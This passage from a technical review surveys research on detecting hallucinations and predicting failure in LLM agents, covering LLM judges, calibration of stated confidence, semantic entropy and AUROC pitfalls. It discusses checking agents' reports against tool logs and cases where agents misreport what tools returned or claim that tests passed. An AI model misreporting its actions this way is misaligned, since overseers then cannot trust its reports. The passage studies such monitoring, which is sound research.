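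The study also uses its own definition of "hallucination", counting a run as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer. This includes runs where an arithmetic slip led to the wrong answer and leaves out runs that invented a detail but still reached the right one.

### How well LLM judges found the responsible step

The dataset contains 693 trajectories, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 have wrong answers. They come from seven agent systems and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, assistant tasks and tool use. Thirteen models acted as judges. Each read the question and the trajectory, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, which step was responsible.

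GPT-5 was best at the first task, with an accuracy of 70.6%. This is modest, since a judge that called every run hallucinated would have been right 63.9% of the time. The table shows how often judges found the responsible step in runs with wrong answers. A judge that missed the hallucination altogether also scored zero for that run.

| Kind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Average of five proprietary models | Random guessing |
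|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 26.8% | 34.6% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 50.7% | 39.7% | 47.9% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 4.9% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| All | 41.1% | 32.7% | 35.7% | 8.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely better than guessing. Reasoning errors were the easiest to locate, probably because a judge can check a calculation from the text alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool-use errors are hard to locate because the judge has to track the state of the environment. This category also includes calls that the agent should have made but didn't, which leave no entry for the judge to find.

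Judges did worse on long runs. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Part of this drop would occur even if GPT-5 read long runs as well as short ones, because long runs have more steps to choose from.

Showing the judge one more step at a time, and stopping as soon as it reported a hallucination, raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's score with the standard method. Token use rose from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved even more, from 19.0% to 35.9%. The method helped little with the simpler task of judging whether a run contained a hallucination, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on it.

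These scores probably understate how well judges would perform in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. Before annotation, they had four models judge each trajectory and dropped every case on which all four agreed, including any on which all four made the same mistake. Those four models were also among the 13 judges in the final test, so the selection may have lowered their scores more than the others'. The team also removed runs with only one or two valid steps and runs that ended without an answer.

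### Planted errors

Naturally occurring errors are hard to label, as the annotators' disagreements show. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, avoided this problem by planting errors themselves. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, covers both factual texts and agent trajectories. For the agent part, a language model altered one turn of a real trajectory and then adjusted the later turns to fit. The planted errors are of three types:

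- In a planning error, the agent acts on an unsupported assumption.
- In a tool-use error, it invents a tool or passes the wrong arguments.
- In a perception error, it misreports what a tool returned. In one example, a database returns the ID 5 and the agent reports 8.

Perception errors are the closest match to the errors a claims check is meant to catch, because the log contains the evidence against the claim. On average, the 14 models tested flagged 83.9% of trajectories with perception errors, 82.4% of those with tool-use errors and 73.3% of those with planning errors.

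Those figures leave out false alarms, and accuracy, which counts them, was much lower. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on English trajectories, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest on Chinese ones, at 64.55%. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, but the models rarely did so. Most models scored close to 50% in Chinese. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered trajectories, a score of 50% means a model flagged sound trajectories as often as faulty ones.

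HaluCheck's scores for finding the first faulty turn are not directly comparable with those in *AgentHallu*. HaluCheck's are higher, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 76.16% in English, but Qiu and colleagues counted only the faulty trajectories that a model had already flagged, while Liu and colleagues counted all of them. A judge that flags half of the faulty trajectories and finds the right step in 80% of those would score 80% by the first method and 40% by the second.

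Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A manual check of 100 trajectories per language found the alterations valid in about 92% of English cases and 84% of Chinese ones. Qiu and colleagues then ran the same 14 models on *AgentHallu*. Models that caught more planted errors also caught more natural ones (r = 0.87), but accuracy on the two benchmarks was only weakly correlated (r = 0.17, not statistically significant). The first correlation may partly reflect how readily each model flags errors. Fine-tuning two small Qwen models on planted errors improved their performance on HaluCheck but reduced it on external agent trajectories.

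### Judges that make mistakes

An LLM judge can hallucinate too. It may overlook an entry, cite one that does not exist, or accept a confident explanation from the agent. A simple safeguard is to make the judge quote the exact text that supports its verdict and give the step number. Software can then check that the text appears at that step, which catches invented evidence but not a judge's misreading of real evidence.

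The three benchmarks do not test whether asking the judge several times makes its verdicts more accurate. *MIRAGE-Bench* comes closest. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 160 cases. When Zhang and colleagues ran it twice more at temperature 1, it matched its own first verdicts 84.9% and 81.9% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, two runs would have agreed at most about 63% of the time (0.756² + 0.244²). Many of the judge's errors therefore probably recur, and a majority vote would not remove those.

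A second judge from another model family might help more, as it does in question answering. *AgentHallu* cannot show how far to trust a unanimous panel, because it left out the cases where all the judges agreed.

### Gaps in the log

A claim marked "absent" is less credible only if the log would have recorded the action. A coding agent may run the integration tests through a script when the log keeps only the first few lines of output, or it may hand the tests to a second agent with a separate log. Either way, the agent's report could be true even though the main log has no matching entry. A careful check would therefore use a fourth mark, "cannot verify", for actions that the log does not reliably cover.

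The software that carries out tool calls, not the agent, should write the log. If an agent writes "integration tests passed" in its notes and later repeats this to the user, the match doesn't show that the tests passed, because the agent made both statements.

Some claims are about things that no log records. An agent may say that it considered three solutions and chose the safest. Its written thoughts might mention three solutions, but they are also model output and do not prove how it made the choice. Transluce pointed out a related problem with o3, which could not see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it could only reconstruct that reasoning.

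Even a complete log can contain false information. If the Carlisle baptism register gives the wrong occupation for Averill's father, an agent that copies it accurately will pass the check even though its claim is false. Detecting the error requires a second source, such as a census return. The same applies when the register is accurate but the entry belongs to another Thomas Averill, because the check can confirm that the agent read "weaver" in the entry but not that it opened the right entry.

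## How early in a run a warning is reliable

Checking an agent's final report cannot undo actions the agent has already taken or recover time it has spent on a wrong path. Researchers have therefore tested whether signals from the first part of a run predict its outcome. Their tests counted all wrong answers and failed tasks, whether or not hallucination caused them, so the results do not show how early a hallucination can be detected.

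### Stated confidence during long searches

*Last Step Matters* tested five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions that can take dozens of web searches to answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 200 | 32.0% | 31.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh (its Chinese counterpart) | 289 | 49.8% | 20.7 |
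| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 157 | 34.1% | 13.5 |

Each model attempted every question eight times at temperature 1. It could make up to 80 calls per run to search Google or open web pages, and it gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at each step. The software also computed four scores from token probabilities. For runs with at least 11 steps, the team measured at every tenth of the run how well each score predicted a wrong final answer.

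At the end of the run, the last stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no score had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and after 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway mean only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

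The main prompt may have contributed to the weak early results. In it, the team asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed, and a run can still fail after a useful search. However, the team also used two different methods to ask Qwen3.5-122B for the probability that its current path would lead to the correct answer, and both gave the same pattern on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh.

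The models were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. Overconfidence does not lower the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of the scores, but it means the raw scores overstate the chance of success.

### Changes of direction

The team attributes this to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches. At the next step it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. A monitor that stopped the agent when its confidence was lowest would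 have ended the run just before it succeeded.

The software counted switches by looking for 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs with human labels, nearly all the switches it detected were real, but it found only 76% of those present. It detected at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average number per run was 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 respectively, and the true figures are probably higher.

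Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Task difficulty does not explain this rise. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose at each difficulty level, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. But steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching. A live monitor could not use this pattern, because the last switch can only be identified after the run ends.

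Confidence was more informative during command-line tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through a run, and the software detected switches in only half of the runs. The team suggests that early actions matter more in these tasks because commands change files, whereas web searches do not. Coding agents also see error messages and test results as they work, which could make their confidence better informed. The study did not distinguish between these explanations.

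### Restarting or intervening

A warning system has to turn confidence into a decision. The table shows the results of predicting failure whenever confidence is below a fixed threshold.

| Point in the run | Threshold | Share of alarms that were right | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| End | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| End | 90% | 88% | 76% |

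On average, 62% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been right 62% of the time. Alarms raised halfway through a run were right hardly more often.

The team then compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ makes the agent pause and revise its plan when its confidence falls below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish and restarts it if its final confidence is below 90%, up to a total of ten runs. When restarting it, BrowseConf-Neg tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For both models tested and all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps.

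These methods differ in more than timing. A restart clears the log, which may contain the original mistake, and gives the agent a hint about which answer to avoid. The result therefore supports this way of restarting, but does not show that every early intervention is a bad idea. Restarting suits web searches better than tasks in which the agent has already sent emails or changed records.

Even a reliable prediction of failure is not enough to decide whether to intervene. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on the *intervention advantage*, the expected benefit of intervening minus that of letting the agent continue. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but asking a clarifying question might prevent failure in only one of them.

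The first mistake in a run may also be the wrong place to intervene. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points in failed runs to estimate their chance of success at each step. They then asked four leading models to identify the first mistake. The agents could often still recover from what looked like the first mistake. At 66% of the steps the models named, the chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step.

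### Comparing finished runs

For two models, *Last Step Matters* also compared stated confidence with ten measures of disagreement across the eight runs of each question. The table gives AUROCs at the end of the run.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp | Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp-zh | Qwen3.5-122B, Last Exam | GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-zh | GLM-4.7, Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
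| Stated confidence (one run) | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.763 | 0.915 | 0.854 | 0.744 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.838 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| Degree-based score | 0.849 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.799 |
| Share of distinct answers | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.820 | 0.811 |
| Variation ratio (dissimilarity of answers) | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.743 |
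| Similarity of wording | 0.861 | 0.814 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.742 |
| Gap between the two most common answers | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary entropy, adjusted for length | 0.827 | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.669 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.832 | 0.667 | 0.613 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.666 |
| SentSAR (entropy adjusted for similar answers) | 0.720 | 0.685 | 0.546 | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
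| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.750 | 0.576 | 0.538 |

Discrete semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.84, but it predicted errors better than stated confidence only on Humanity's Last Exam. The share of distinct answers and the gap between the two most common answers also beat stated confidence there. On the two browsing benchmarks, the confidence score from a single run predicted errors better than any comparison of eight runs.

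Part of this advantage may come from differences between runs of the same question. Stated confidence can vary from run to run, but all eight runs share one entropy score, so entropy cannot be used to tell which of them succeeded.

Semantic entropy computed from token probabilities did much worse than the discrete version, although Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference between the two for ordinary questions. One possible reason for the gap is that an agent copies its answer from a page it has just read, so the answer has a high probability even if the page is the wrong one.

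### Why step scores do not give a run score

Multiplying the confidence of every step might seem a natural way to predict success partway through a run. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and a single wrong step ruins the run. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the result depends on how the errors are linked:

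- If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% of runs succeed.
- If no two errors ever fall in the same run, each step spoils a different 5% of runs and only 50% succeed.

An agent that states 95% confidence at every step can be perfectly calibrated, yet its chance of completing the task can range from 50% to 95%, depending on how the outcomes of the steps are correlated. For two steps that each succeed with probability p, the chance that both succeed is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Lin and colleagues show that the correct way to calculate the chance of completing the task is to multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did.

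In a test on ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3.5-9B had up to 50 steps to complete each task. A step counted as wrong if it increased the number of steps that a built-in planner needed to reach the goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of making no wrong step, but the real figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the real figure was 27%. The products were too low because errors tended to cluster in the same runs.

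Multiplying the step scores also does not account for an agent recovering from a wrong step. The alternative is to ask the agent how likely it is to complete the whole task, then compare its forecast with the outcome.

### Calibration at checkpoints

For this purpose, Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). The procedure is as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, such as every step, record the agent's forecast that the whole run will succeed.
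2. Pair each forecast with the run's final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Group the forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 70%.
4. In each band, take the difference between the average forecast and the share of successes, ignoring its sign.
5. Average the differences, weighting each band by its number of checkpoints.

The TC-ECE can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent forecasts a 65% chance of success for two equal groups of runs, at the start of the runs in the first group and at the end of those in the second. If 85% of the first group and 45% of the second succeed, the overall success rate is 65% and the TC-ECE is 0, even though the forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points at both stages. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the success rate at different stages, where a positive gap means overconfidence.

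| Model and task | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | AUROC of stated forecast | AUROC of step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 | – | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the 50-step limit fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this, and counting steps predicted failure much better than their forecasts did.

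Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. Adjusting them to match the observed success rates reduced the TC-ECE to less than 0.001 but brought the AUROC to only 0.498. The adjusted forecast was almost the same number every time, so it was well calibrated but useless for deciding which runs to stop.

The ALFWorld runs also show how useful a good early warning could be. In runs with an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because undoing the error used up too many of the remaining steps.

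### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Confidence at a single step can be misleading because an earlier guess may have determined it. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each step into two parts. *Intrinsic uncertainty* remains when the earlier decisions are fixed. *Extrinsic uncertainty* comes from those decisions, and the paper defines it using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one choice reduces uncertainty about another.

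Suppose an agent is equally likely to search for Thomas Averill in Derby or Carlisle, and then always opens the entry it finds. Within a run, the second action is certain, so its intrinsic uncertainty is 0. Across runs, the agent opens each entry half the time, so the second action has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, all of which comes from the first step.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of actions. UProp uses a cheaper approximation:

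1. At each step, sample ten possible actions and pick one of them at random to carry out.
2. Estimate the intrinsic uncertainty from the probabilities of the ten actions.
3. Estimate the inherited part from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the actions carried out.
4. Add the two parts over all steps and adjust for the length of the run.
5. Repeat for ten complete runs and average the scores of those that reached the answer under test.

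UProp measures how much actions differ by comparing their text, so two wordings of the same command can look like a real disagreement. Like other methods that compare paths, it can also penalize harmless choices.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on Linux tasks from AgentBench and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts. They compared it with seven existing scores, each averaged over the steps. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failed tasks or wrong answers.

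| Model | AgentBench, best existing score | AgentBench, UProp | StrategyQA, best existing score | StrategyQA, UProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.766 | 0.814 | 0.698 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.729 | 0.767 | 0.575 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.617 |

UProp had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten cases, but two of those leads were only 0.002. Removing inherited uncertainty lowered its AUROC on AgentBench by 0.04 to 0.07, so inherited uncertainty contains useful information. Intrinsic uncertainty made up most of the total in the first few steps, and inherited uncertainty made up most of it later.

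That pattern is compatible with path switching. Inherited uncertainty measures how strongly later actions depend on earlier ones, and an agent's later actions may depend very little on a line of search it has dropped. UProp scores complete runs, so its results do not show that it could warn of failure halfway through.

### Why the results differ

Early disagreement between runs was a weak warning of failure, even on short search tasks. In Mehta's tests on HotpotQA, agreement at the second step predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps, but this doesn't show whether those runs failed.

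Results on customer-service tasks are harder to reconcile with these findings, because stated confidence was weak there even over complete runs. Oh and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.69 on τ²-bench, but they averaged confidence over the whole run. *Last Step Matters* found that averaging over all steps instead of using the last one lowered the AUROC by about 0.13, so averaging could account for much of the gap.

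The choice of model is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference between customer service and research tasks. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence was close to chance on τ²-bench, while the same model scored 0.80 to 0.92 at the end of research tasks. A research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question. In customer service, success may depend on a company rule the agent has overlooked or a request it has misunderstood. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the studies also used different prompts, and nobody has shown which factor matters most.

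Some methods find useful signals earlier. RUPA, which also looks at repetition and errors, outperformed other scores on partial runs. *Last Step Matters* found a similar advantage when GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, confidence did better, with 0.93 against 0.81 for the monitor.

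Predictors trained on labelled runs can also give warnings on customer-service tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes one that stops a run when it can predict success or failure with at least 90% confidence. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early, correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the model's hidden states after only the first exchange with the environment.

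Early predictions of failure, like disagreement between runs, may mostly reflect how difficult the task is. If an agent always solves one task and always fails another, a predictor could achieve a perfect AUROC by reading only the instructions, but it wouldn't help a user decide which of several runs of the same task to stop. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

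*PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains a monitor on partial runs, gives an example of two runs that begin identically but reach different outcomes. No monitor that reads only the log could tell them apart before they diverge.

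## How the accuracy of these checks is measured, and what they cost

The same check can get very different scores in different studies. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the *Nature* study. It scored much lower in two other comparisons, with 0.60 in *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) and 0.58 to 0.62 in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different models. They also labelled answers differently and asked different mixes of questions, either of which can change a score a great deal.

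### How answers get their labels

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need a set of answers labelled right or wrong. Human labels are the most trustworthy but take a long time to collect, so most studies use software to compare each answer with a reference answer. One common method counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summaries, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and turns its length into a score from 0 to 1. Studies typically label an answer right if it scores above 0.3.

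Suppose the reference is "Carlisle" and a model answers "Thomas Averill was born in the city of Carlisle". One of the nine words matches, so the word-overlap score is 0.2 and the software marks a correct answer wrong. If the reference is "He was born in Carlisle", the wrong answer "He was born in Derby" matches four of the five words, so it scores 0.8 and the software marks it correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that ROUGE often differed from human judgements. When they replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge, which matched human judgements more closely, the scores of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9%.

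They also found that measuring the length of an answer could rival much more complex detectors. Word-overlap scoring alone can produce this result. Imagine a test in which every answer is correct, but half are single names and half are full sentences. If ROUGE marks all the sentences wrong and all the names right, a detector that counts words will have a perfect AUROC of 1.0, even though the data contains no hallucinations. Length can also be a real signal, for example if a model writes more when it is unsure. Comparing answers of similar length would help separate the two explanations.

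Newer studies label answers in other ways, which have their own weaknesses. Bera and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a reference answer. A correct sentence may fail this test when the reference is a single name, so length could have affected their labels too. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini judged each answer by comparing it with the accepted answers and, where available, known wrong ones. This should handle differences in wording better, but the judge's own mistakes lead to wrong labels.

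### Combined signals and the mix of questions

BEACON feeds 31 measurements into a classifier trained on labelled answers. Mistral 7B answers each question once without random sampling, 25 times with it, and once with step-by-step reasoning, then answers a reworded version once. The measurements include semantic entropy, the similarity of the answers, and whether reasoning or rewording changes the answer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for a check modelled on SelfCheckGPT.

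This comparison is unfair to the simpler methods. BEACON's classifier learned from 70% of the labelled data, while Bera and colleagues used the other scores without training. One of those scores, a measure of how answers cluster, had an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing it would have given 0.72, the best result of any single signal, and a trained classifier can learn to reverse it. A fairer test would train the same kind of classifier on semantic entropy alone and measure how much the other signals add.

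The mix of questions may also have raised BEACON's score. The model got 27% of the answers wrong on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 85% on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts. Imagine a detector that ignores the answers and gives every question the error rate of its dataset. From the published sizes and error rates of the seven datasets, its AUROC would be about 0.78, even though it could not tell right from wrong answers within any of them. (The sizes add up to 6,017 questions, although the paper gives the total as 7,617.)

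When the team trained and tested on one dataset at a time, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. These scores are all below the overall 0.81, which suggests that part of the overall score comes from differences between datasets, but the single-dataset classifiers also had less training data. The team also rescaled the measurements within each dataset, which should hide some of these differences. A deployed system would not know which dataset a user's question belongs to, so it could not rescale in the same way.

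### A broad comparison

OpenHalDet makes detectors easier to compare by giving them all the same answers, samples and labels. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool calls. For the methods that compare samples, each model generated five samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
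|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compares samples* | | | | |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SAR (entropy adjusted for similar answers) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
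| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| *Uses one answer* | | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy came last among the sampling methods for all four models, probably in part because some answers were long. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.50 to 0.55 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step. Two solutions can reach the same number through different steps without entailing each other, so correct answers may end up in separate groups.

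How the benchmark weights samples may also matter. It weights each sample by its probability, and the paper does not mention the length correction that Farquhar and colleagues used. If the log probabilities of two long solutions differ by 5, the more probable one gets about 150 times the weight of the other, and the entropy is close to 0 even if the solutions disagree.

The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT also did better on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92, so long answers do not fully explain its advantage. Unlike semantic entropy, it can also flag a main answer that none of the samples agree with.

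The low scores in the table may still be too high. Li and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high or low score meant hallucination, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance, would be reported as 0.55. Some of the test sets are also very small. On 33 answers from the coding benchmark HumanEval, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.76.

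Stated confidence worked poorly for the smaller models but better for Llama 3.3 70B, where it averaged 0.71 across seven datasets. The best sampling method averaged 0.67 and semantic entropy 0.62. A ranking of methods based on small models may therefore not apply to larger ones.

### Languages with little training data

Most of these tests used English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and drew 20 samples per question. The table shows averages over the four models for questions about capitals, such as the seat of a US county. All rows except the first are AUROCs.

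| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word-counting variant | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained in the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained in English | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detection performance falls much less than the models' accuracy. In Bengali, for example, accuracy was 64% lower than in English, while the AUROC of semantic entropy was only 14% lower. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and semantic entropy's margin above chance fell by about half, from 0.21 to 0.11. The loss also depends on the question. For questions about official languages, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.69 in all five languages.

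Labelling errors may explain some of the drop. The software accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, so it rejected correct names with a different spelling. A manual check of 50 Hindi answers about capitals from the 70B model found 10 wrong labels. If a share *a* of the answers labelled "wrong" are actually correct, and a share *b* of those labelled "correct" are actually wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5), where *A* is the true AUROC, provided the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score.

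For this model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 in Hindi, and the software marked 56% of the model's answers wrong. If all the labelling errors were correct answers marked wrong, they would make up about 36% of that group, and the true AUROC would be about 0.69. In English, the AUROC would rise from 0.71 to about 0.74 if the 10% of answers that were mislabelled were all wrong answers marked correct. The gap between the languages would shrink from 0.09 to 0.05. This is a rough estimate because only 50 answers were checked per language.

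A probe trained on English answers was close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but training on all five languages raised its AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.71. A developer who wants to use a probe in several languages therefore needs labelled answers in each of them.

### What AUROC hides

How many alarms will be false depends on how often the model is wrong, which an AUROC does not show. Suppose a threshold catches 70% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at three error rates. The highest, 72%, is the average error rate for Bengali questions about capitals.

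| Error rate | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 16% | 15 | 2% |
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 70% | 120 | 20% |
| 72% | 504 | 56 | 90% | 216 | 49% |

How far a reviewer can trust a check depends on the model's error rate as well as the check's AUROC. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer has to read more than six flagged answers, on average, to find one error. If it is wrong 72% of the time, nearly every flagged answer is wrong, but so are about half of the answers that pass the check.

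Errors that a detector can't distinguish from correct answers, such as those a model repeats every time, also limit which thresholds are usable. For example, a detector might score 60% of errors higher than any correct answer but score the other 40% no differently from correct answers. Its AUROC would be 0.80, and it could catch half of the errors without flagging any correct answers. To catch 90% of the errors, it would have to flag 75% of the correct answers.

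### Setting a threshold

To use a score, a developer has to choose a threshold, and should do so using labelled answers that are kept out of the final test. These answers should come from the same model, prompts and sampling settings as the deployed system. The more accurate the model is, the more answers someone has to label to find the same number of errors. At an error rate of 5%, finding 50 errors takes about 1,000 labelled answers. If the threshold catches 70% of those 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is still roughly 57% to 83%.

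*Conformal* methods replace this estimate with a guarantee. Suppose a developer wants to flag at most 10% of correct answers:

1. Collect 199 correct answers and calculate the suspicion score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the 180th score, because 180 is 90% of 199 + 1.
4. Flag a new answer only if its score is above the threshold.

If a new correct answer comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands above the 180th score is at most 20/200, or 10%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, provided the old and new answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. A new model version or a change in what users ask can break this assumption.

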